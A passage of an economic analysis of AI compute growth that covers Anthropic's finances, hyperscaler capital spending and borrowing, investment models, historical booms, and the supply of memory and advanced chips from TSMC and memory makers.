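There is a fairly good case that the slowdown is temporary. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.6× a year. Revenue also kept rising, with the $81 billion pace reported in November about 19% above the third quarter's. Thezvi blames the slowdown on a run of less popular Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI, and expected Opus 5.5 to help. Anthropic also told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute, in which case a lack of chips may have held back sales.

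That last explanation fits the third quarter less well. Anthropic spent about three-quarters more on compute than in the second quarter, but its revenue grew by a smaller percentage. High rental prices and a larger share of compute for research could explain the difference, but so could weaker demand. Anthropic's revenue is also less certain than the payments it owes. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimated that another 5–7% came from customers who were breaking its rules and whom it cut off in August.

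Anthropic could pay for what it has ordered even if its revenue grew much more slowly than it has recently. If it spends a little under 60% of revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to cover annual payments of $117 billion. Revenue would have to grow about 1.4× a year from $81 billion to reach that level by mid-2029, the middle of the demanding period.

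Anthropic might not go bankrupt soon even if it stopped growing. Suppose its revenue stayed at $81 billion, its costs other than compute stayed at about $22 billion a year, and it signed no new commitments and cancelled whatever it could. It would spend about $12 billion more than it earned in the first year and $58 billion more in each later year through 2030. Its $237 billion would just cover these shortfalls, ignoring interest, taxes and the arrangements with no fixed price. If revenue fell by a third, the money would run out in early 2030.

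A stall in Anthropic's sales growth would slow the growth of training runs more than it would hurt the company's ability to pay. Suppliers and lenders agreed to the present deals because they expected sales to keep multiplying, and after a stall they would have little reason to back larger ones. Anthropic's compute spending would then grow only as its existing contracts provide, by about 1.5× a year to the end of the decade. At that rate, spending on the largest run would take nearly six years to rise tenfold, unless Anthropic gave it a larger share of its compute.

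## Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI can rent only the computing capacity that others have paid to build. Most of the money for it comes from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which analysts call hyperscalers. Their capital spending has risen about fivefold since 2022.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the figures up to 2025 from company filings and estimated the 2027 figures from contracts and leases the companies have signed. In the table below, the 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except for Oracle's, which is Wachter and Wachter's forecast.

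| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | about 795 | 1,090 |
| Share of US output | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
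| Share of world output ($104 trillion) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Excluding Oracle, the group spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its spending guidance for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies have told investors to expect more spending in 2027, using phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more".

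These sums are large compared with the cost of any training run so far. A $50 billion run, a hundred times as expensive as Grok 4's, would need data centres costing about $330 billion, or 42% of what the five companies are spending in 2026. The companies are therefore already building on the scale such a run would need, but this capacity is for many users at once.

### What the totals include

IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimates that about 75% of this money goes to AI and most of the rest to ordinary cloud computing. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for about two-thirds of its spending in the third quarter. If the companies still spend $150 billion a year on everything else, as they did before the boom, AI would account for about 80% of the 2026 total.

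Published totals differ for three main reasons. The first is whether they include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Fitzgerald includes them and gets over $515 billion for four companies in the first nine months of 2026. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, gives $496.7 billion for purchases of property and equipment.

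Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the table's 2025 figures for both companies leave out the second half of that year. Microsoft's guidance for 2026 also includes more leases than its earlier figures do. As a result, the table's figure of 109% overstates growth in 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a rise of 87%, from $416 billion to $777 billion.

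Finally, totals differ because they count different companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a total of $957 billion for 2026 from the research firm TrendForce, which also counts ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The five-company total also leaves out xAI and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which Wachter and Wachter estimate would together add about $88 billion in 2026. That omission may soon matter more, because SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

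Dividing worldwide spending by American output also exaggerates AI's share of the American economy. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI infrastructure built in the United States and got about 0.8% of output for the first quarter of 2026. This estimate treats spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend as AI spending, then adds data-centre construction and networking equipment. The five companies' spending gives a roughly similar figure when limited to AI in the United States. They spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026. If 75% of that was for AI and 70% of that AI spending was in the United States, the yearly rate was about 1.1% of American output.

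### Why cash flow is a threshold

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before any investment, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capital spending. While free cash flow is positive, managers can expand without raising money. Once it turns negative, they have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares, and outsiders gain a say in how fast the company grows.

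The American cloud companies spent 41% of their operating cash flow on capital investment in 2023. The investment bank Jefferies expected that share to reach 92% in 2026, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five companies' combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted exponential trends to quarterly accounts from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the estimate about one quarter earlier or later.

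The prediction was right. Finance.ua, relaying the *Financial Times*, gives each company's free cash flow for that quarter.

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

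The combined figure was negative even without Oracle, which had already turned negative. Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than their trends implied, but one quarter is weak evidence. That quarter, Alphabet paid a European fine and bought inventory for its chip business, and Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four companies in the table took in $498 billion and spent almost exactly as much.

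Analysts expected the five companies' yearly operating cash flow to rise by about $340 billion from 2025 to 2027 and their yearly capital spending to rise by $534 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). That is $1.57 of extra investment for each extra dollar of cash flow. The companies still had cash to spare in 2025, which covers part of the difference, but they can use it only once.

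How much outside money these companies will need depends on whether their spending continues to follow its trend or, as analysts expect, levels off. The next table starts with both spending and cash flow at $750 billion in 2026, close to the actual figures. The consensus forecasts come from Vanguard.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow, growing 23% a year | Spending if it grows 70% a year | Outside money needed | Consensus forecast of spending | Outside money needed |
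|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 923 | 1,275 | 352 | 1,100 | 177 |
| 2028 | 1,135 | 2,168 | 1,033 | 1,200 | 65 |
| 2029 | 1,396 | 3,685 | 2,289 | 1,100 | none |

Bank of America forecasts a shortfall of about $163 billion on spending of $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. This forecast is close to the consensus case. If the companies keep increasing their spending by 70% a year, they will need about $1 trillion in outside funding in 2028 alone.

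Under the consensus forecast, capital spending would grow only about 1.1× a year between 2026 and 2030. At that rate, if the largest training run kept the same share of capital spending, spending on it would take about 20 years to rise tenfold.

Analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending, though. A Barron's analysis carried by Mint found that they had raised their forecasts for the 2027 financial year by an average of 183% per company, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. Their forecast for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Flat forecasts after 2027 may only mean that analysts have not revised their figures for those years yet.

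### What replaces the cash

The easiest source of money for more capital spending is what used to go to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, so neither has any buybacks left to cut.

The five companies also sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. New debt rose from 9% of capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026). The companies borrowed more than they needed to cover the cash-flow gap because they also pay dividends and like to keep reserves.

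For a long time, big technology companies had not sold shares to raise money, but in June 2026 Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale. About $45 billion was for general purposes, including AI, and most of the rest was to cover taxes on employees' shares. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. These chip suppliers would then be helping to finance their own customer, as Broadcom already does for Anthropic.

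Leases are harder to see in the accounts. A developer borrows money, builds a data centre and rents it to a cloud company for 15 years or more. The cloud company pays little at the start, and the lease doesn't appear as a debt on its balance sheet until it begins. FactSet puts the five companies' total for such commitments at about $820 billion, slightly more than their capital spending for 2026. Meta, for example, is paying for only 20% of two sites in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It will rent them from 2028 and 2029.

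Much of the money for such projects comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, predicts that private credit's role will grow rapidly. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, which summarises a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh, describes the same shift from self-funding to financing through landlords, private lenders and companies set up for a single project.

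These methods let companies keep spending past the cash-flow threshold, but they also make that spending harder to cut. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, as well as $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. If demand is lower than expected, Alphabet will still owe much of that money.

### Oracle and the limits of credit

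Oracle was the first of the five whose capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow, so its lenders were the first to react. In the year to May 2026, it spent $55.7 billion on capital investment, or 174% of the $32 billion its operations generated, up from 47% four years earlier. On 9 July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, citing the surge in spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers, above all OpenAI.

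One more cut to Oracle's credit rating would put its bonds in speculative grade, often called junk. Many insurers and pension funds can hold only small amounts of such bonds, so Oracle would have to borrow from fewer lenders at higher rates. Oracle already has some customers pay in advance or supply their own chips, but a customer such as OpenAI then has to raise the money itself.

Moody's, another rating agency, warned in July that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at all five companies and CoreWeave, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Moody's still considered the balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft very strong. According to FactSet, each of these four owes about one year's earnings or less, measured before interest, tax and depreciation, and cash in the bank offsets some of that debt.

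That leaves them a lot of room to borrow. The four companies' operations bring in about $660 billion a year. If each borrowed another half-year's worth of that money, they would raise $330 billion, enough to cover the shortfall Bank of America estimates for two years, but only a third of the gap that 70% growth would open in 2028. So lenders are unlikely to stop the largest companies in 2027, but could well slow them in 2028.

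Shareholders may object sooner. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and gives managers a strong personal reason to spend less, even though it doesn't reduce the company's cash.

### What automating labour is worth

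The companies accept these risks because the possible prize is enormous. Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, and AI that could do every job would capture much of that. Spending more now could bring that point forward. In a simple version of the argument, the spending is worthwhile if

> cost < yearly value of full automation × years gained × discount for waiting

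Suppose full automation would be worth $50 trillion a year, extra spending would bring it six months closer, and it is still ten years away. At a discount rate of 5% a year, society should be willing to pay about $15 trillion for that extra spending. A company that expects to keep a tenth of the value, and gives the plan a one-in-ten chance of working, should be willing to pay only about $150 billion. Much of the disagreement about AI investment is about how much of the value a company could keep and how likely the plan is to work.

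Epoch AI built a fuller version, the GATE simulation, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025). In the simulation, investment buys chips and research, which together increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks and lets more copies of it work on each one. Output rises, and part of the gain is reinvested in AI. But building up compute faster costs more per unit, and tasks that AI can't yet do limit the value of the tasks it can do.

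In GATE, a single imaginary planner, rather than companies, decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Under the model's default settings, it invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five cloud companies actually invested about $380 billion that year, and not all of it in AI.

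Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the figure. They first assumed that developers ignore most of the benefits their research brings to others, but this barely changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Investment fell to 15% of world output, still around 40 times the actual level. They suggest several reasons for the remaining gap, including fear of regulation or heavy taxes, but can't say which matters most.

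The simplest explanation is that GATE's planner counts every benefit to consumers, whereas a company can count only what customers pay it. The planner also has no rivals, creditors or share price. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called the planner a reasonable place to start but thought the model needed taxes, subsidies and other forces that make private returns differ from social returns. GATE also assumes that software can replace physical workers without robots and that data never runs short, both of which make AI investment look more attractive than it is. Leaving out technological progress outside AI has the opposite effect.

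Another reason for caution is that GATE's default settings produce world economic growth of 23% in 2027, a forecast that the two hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found astonishing and that Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. In a plain-language summary, also called *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. The model is more useful for explaining why investors might spend more. If they came to believe that full automation was near and that they could keep a fair part of the proceeds, they would have reason to spend many times what they spend now.

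### What investors must already believe

Wachter and Wachter instead take the spending as given and calculate how much more productive AI must have become for it to make sense.

They start from 2022, when the five companies invested $155 billion. They assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, which gives a starting stock of $620 billion. Then AI suddenly becomes *m* times as productive. In their model, the best response is to own *m* times as much equipment. The companies build up to that level in the first year and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three, so their total investment over four years is

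> 620 × (*m* − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × *m*

Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 came to $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7. Managers are behaving as if AI had made their equipment 2.7 times as productive. Three-quarters of that total was still a forecast when Wachter and Wachter wrote, but *m* would still be 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched their figure for 2026.

Future capital spending depends on whether there are more jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

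| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI's share of US output | Extra US output from AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The last column is the most relevant to training runs. If AI makes no further jump, the companies need only replace old equipment, and their spending falls to a little over half its 2026 level. After two more jumps, it settles at about four times the 2026 level. Even then, spending on the largest run could rise tenfold only if that run's share of the total also grew about 2.5-fold.

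The method shows what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers can be wrong. They add that if the productivity gain doesn't arrive, the result will be history's largest misallocation of capital. They set the chances at 50% because that value represents the greatest uncertainty, not because evidence pointed to it.

Competition could also inflate the estimate. If five companies each build enough to serve 30% of the same market, together they build 50% more than it needs, and adding up their investments overstates what any of them could reasonably expect. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump in productivity ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Higher prices for memory and other components have also raised spending without adding equipment, and in the model those dollars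 count as a sign of confidence.

### Railways and telecoms

Earlier investment booms give some idea of how much an economy can put into one technology. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the American telecoms boom peaked at about 1.5% of output in the late 1990s. The five cloud companies' worldwide spending passed that share in 2026, reaching 2.5%. AI investment inside the United States probably hasn't, since Juniewicz put it at 0.8% early in the year. Nangle, in the *Financial Times*, puts AI investment at about 1% of American output, roughly half the dotcom boom's share on a broader definition.

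British railway construction took around 7% of national income at its peak in 1847, roughly three times the share of American output that the five companies spend now. To match that share, they would have to spend about $2.3 trillion a year, which they would reach around 2028 if their spending grew 70% a year from its 2026 level. The railways are therefore a precedent for spending on that scale, though Britain couldn't sustain it for long.

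The British railway boom and the American telecoms boom both ended when outside funding ran out. British investors had bought railway shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments. When interest rates rose in 1847, many couldn't pay, and the new lines earned less than their promoters had promised. American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, but traffic grew far more slowly than capacity. By 2002, less than 3% of the fibre was in use, and lenders had stopped refinancing the companies that owned it.

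The cloud companies started out safer than the railways because they funded most of their early AI spending from profits. They have borrowed and leased more since 2024, which is making them more like the railways, although they still have large businesses that would survive an AI crash.

### Too little or too much

Continued buying by customers is the best evidence that spending is still too low. Amazon's cloud revenue was 39% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Jessica Wachter told Barron's that worries about the spending were probably overblown, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which are customers of the cloud companies, have shown that people will pay for AI. Epoch AI adds that all five companies remain profitable, and increasingly so. Their profits make their finances look somewhat better than they are, because the companies pay for a server at once but spread its cost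 over five or six years in their accounts.

AI spending could be a bubble even if the technology succeeds. In June the BIS compared the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble and the dotcom boom, each of which, according to Fortune (2026), began with a real technological breakthrough and ended in a recession. A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models the build-out as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, each company invests in the hope of winning, and together they invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) describes how debt now ties cloud companies, suppliers and private lenders together, so a slowdown has more ways to spread.

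GATE and the BIS paper reach opposite conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about who invests. GATE assumes a planner who captures all the benefits and so should invest far more than companies do now, while the BIS paper assumes rivals competing for the same customers, who can easily invest too much. Both could be right if AI turns out to be immensely valuable and competition passes most of the gains on to users. The historian John Turner calls this a "useful bubble", in which investors lose money but society keeps the infrastructure.

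A crash would make it harder for laboratories to raise money, but those that survived could rent chips cheaply, as internet companies used cheap fibre after 2002. A single training run could then take a much larger share of the world's compute. This opportunity wouldn't last long, because about 60% of the cloud companies' 2026 spending on data centres is for processors and servers, which they expect to use for five or six years at most, whereas fibre in the ground lasts for decades.

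## The supply of memory and advanced chips in 2026

Meta raised its 2026 capital spending guidance largely because components had become more expensive, so part of the increase bought no extra compute. A company can double its budget within a year, but a new chip factory takes at least three years to reach full output. The amount of compute that extra money buys therefore depends heavily on what suppliers decided to build several years earlier.

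### From wafer to AI chip

Nvidia designs AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC prints the processor's circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into separate pieces called logic dies. Printing the finest patterns requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

A processor can work only as fast as memory supplies it with data. Ordinary working memory, called DRAM, is too slow for AI chips, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks many layers of DRAM. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Micron's stacks have 12 to 16 layers, and each bit of HBM uses the factory capacity of about three bits of ordinary memory, according to *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026). Making more HBM therefore leaves much less memory for phones and laptops.

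In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

Advanced packaging was the scarcest of these components until TSMC expanded its capacity, and then memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. Logic dies were easier to get, because the four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic capacity and could outbid makers of phones and computers for more. There will be less capacity left to bid for as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

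Packaging was scarce again by mid-2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the shortage was limiting customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed a competing technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Memory is also the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four designers' component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. If the errors in the cost estimates all shifted memory's share in the same direction, it could have been as low as 54% or as high as 73% at the end of 2025. The share is probably higher now, because most of the rise in memory prices came later.

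### How fast new compute is growing

The computing power of new AI chips has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. It grew roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 set off the first surge. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

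The 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar has been uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Between chip generations, performance improvements do little to offset a rise in prices.

Nvidia's revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to the news agency Xinhua. If spending on all AI chips also doubled while their computing power grew 2.5×, each dollar bought 1.25× as much compute, about half the usual improvement. This check is rough because Nvidia is one of several sellers and 2.5× is an average over more than two years.

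Counting operations also leaves out the extra memory buyers get. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the older H200. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6×. More memory per chip probably contributed to the faster growth in agent capacity, so higher prices aren't the only reason memory's share of the cost is rising.

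### What extra money buys

The effect of prices on compute is simple to calculate:

> growth in compute = growth in spending ÷ growth in price per unit of compute

If spending doubles and prices rise 30%, compute grows by 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5×. Almost a quarter of the doubled budget goes to higher prices. If suppliers couldn't produce anything extra, doubling spending would double the price.

The memory market came close to that in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that third-quarter DRAM revenue was almost $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. If the 4% is also growth over a year, the average price rose about 4.5-fold. The 4% may instead be growth over one quarter, but even if shipments grew that fast in all four quarters,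 the price still rose fourfold. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, which fits either reading.

Most of the memory makers' additional revenue became profit. SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won, up from 24.4 trillion a year earlier. Its operating profit rose from 11.4 trillion to 83.3 trillion won, an increase equal to about 90% of the additional revenue. Micron's revenue rose 379% and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 87%, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

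TSMC has chosen not to raise prices that much. Wei said customers couldn't survive a fourfold or fivefold increase, and joked that he envied the memory makers' margins. So TSMC allocates its scarce wafers among its customers instead of selling them to the highest bidder, and a newcomer may not get any by offering more money.

KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, estimates that memory took 14% of AI infrastructure investment in 2025 and will take 40% in 2026, as reported by Kim (2026) in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. These shares are lower than Epoch AI's 63% because they compare memory with the cost of whole data centres instead of chip components alone. Meta's capital spending is nearly doubling, from $72 billion to about $140 billion. If memory's share of that spending matches KB's estimates, Meta's spending on everything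 else is rising by only about 35%, from $62 billion to $84 billion.

KB expects memory to make up 57% of the cloud companies' spending in 2027. It says they plan to spend $1.3 trillion that year, 60% more than in 2026, so their spending on everything except memory would grow only about 15%. KB was arguing that memory companies' stocks were undervalued, so it had a reason to make the shortage look severe. But TrendForce's estimate of memory's share in 2027 is even higher, at 68%.

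Higher prices matter less to a laboratory that wants to enlarge one training run, because it can still buy a larger share of the existing chips. But when all buyers increase their spending at once, they mostly bid against one another.

### Why suppliers build cautiously

In January 2026 TSMC (2026) told investors that a new factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, so its spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to the next year's. SemiWiki (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that bringing a fab to full production then takes another one to two years.

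A fab costs almost as much when idle as when busy, so a company can lose a lot of money if it builds one and demand then disappears. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. After months of questioning the cloud companies, he was convinced the demand was real. But he still discounts customers' forecasts, because each customer may be honest about its own plans while the total is too high, or as he put it, "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

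Memory makers are cautious too. SK hynix said in July that it would buy equipment in phases as customers confirmed their demand, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix rejects peak fears after record quarter* (2026). On the day it reported its record quarterly results, its shares fell by as much as 21% in a wider market slump. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed down, whether for lack of funding or because laboratories developed new models more slowly.

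Even so, suppliers are expanding faster than before. TSMC raised its capital budget from about $41 billion in 2025 to $60–64 billion in 2026. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* (2026) reports that TSMC is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, up from its usual four or five. In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts on average expect a budget of $75 billion in 2027, 21% above the middle of the 2026 range, and UBS expects $90 billion, 45% above it. Both increases are smaller than the 60% rise KB expects in the cloud companies' spending.

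The dates for TSMC below come from two Taiwanese reports, NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) and 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*.

| Company | New capacity | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X fab, for HBM | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix | First phase of the Yongin site | Full operation in 2027 |
| TSMC | 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
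| TSMC | Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC | Another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC | Second fab in Japan | 2028 |
| TSMC | Third fab in Arizona | 2028 at the earliest |
| Micron | More factory space for DRAM | Late 2028 and after |

TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, in 2027. Samsung, by contrast, has raised its investment but doesn't expect its memory output to grow, because newer kinds of HBM need larger dies with more layers, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). It expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027 and last into 2028, while SK hynix expects it to last through 2030. Both companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts and sign long contracts, but the customers' behaviour suggests that they do believe them.

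Chip factories also need ASML's lithography machines. ASML sold 17 EUV systems for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Some customers already want to order for 2030. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no equipment bottleneck because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. A company that decides late to build a factory may wait longer for machines.

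### If buyers pay in advance

Large buyers already pay memory makers in advance. Samsung plans to put 60–70% of its memory capacity under long-term contracts, usually for five years, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*. Customers pay large deposits, and some contracts set a minimum price. SK hynix has similar contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and EUV machines.

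SK hynix hardly needs the money, since it plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, more than TSMC's entire capital budget. These contracts protect it against a fall in demand because the customers take on part of the risk. That can persuade a supplier to start a fab earlier or build a larger one, but it doesn't make construction faster. If buyers guaranteed enough demand at the start of 2027 to justify extra fabs, those fabs would begin production in 2029 or 2030 and reach full output between 2030 and 2032. A three-year crossing period that began at the same time as construction would end before most of them reached full output.

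Some measures can increase supply sooner. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, and ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. Suppliers can also divert capacity from other products. Shipments of phones and computers have already fallen about 20%, according to TechRadar, so some of this diversion has happened.

TSMC's forecasts give a rough idea of how fast supply could grow on present plans. In January the company expected its revenue from AI processors to grow by a little under 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. If each dollar bought 1.49× as much compute as the year before, compute would grow about 2.3× a year, close to the recent rate of 2.5×. In July Wei said that growth would be stronger than the January forecast but gave no new figure. Advance payments could raise growth somewhat above TSMC's plans towards the end of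 the decade. But for world compute to quadruple every year, chip sales would have to grow 2.7× a year, which seems out of reach while fabs take so long to build.

The contracts also determine who will get the chips. SK hynix has sold all its HBM and DRAM until 2029 and says demand for HBM is twice what it can supply, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). Samsung has allocated all its 2027 output of HBM4, the latest generation. A laboratory that decided in 2028 to expand suddenly would have to buy or rent from companies that had signed contracts years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this more easily than a newcomer, since they already rent from the largest of those companies.

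### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes every leading AI chip, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade, a war or a large earthquake could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. No amount of spending could quickly replace that production, because other manufacturers would need years to build fabs and learn to make the same designs.

TSMC is slowly spreading its production beyond Taiwan. It now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, which should eventually have about 30% of its most advanced capacity, but it hasn't set a date for reaching that share. Of the nearly 20 fabs it is building, 13 are in Taiwan. Wei said expansion is easiest there, though he worries about the island's electricity supply. Processors made in Arizona also need advanced packaging, and in January TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant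 in the state.

New memory and chip factories will keep much of the industry in Taiwan and South Korea, which together accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 13% for the United States.

If all new supply stopped at the end of 2026, laboratories could still use the chips already in operation, roughly 40 million H100-equivalents assuming the total grew 2.5-fold during the year. A run with ten times Grok 4's compute would need about 5% of them for 100 days, which a large laboratory could probably manage. A run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would need about half of them, far more than any single company has.

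## Colossus 2 and the time it takes to build a gigawatt data centre

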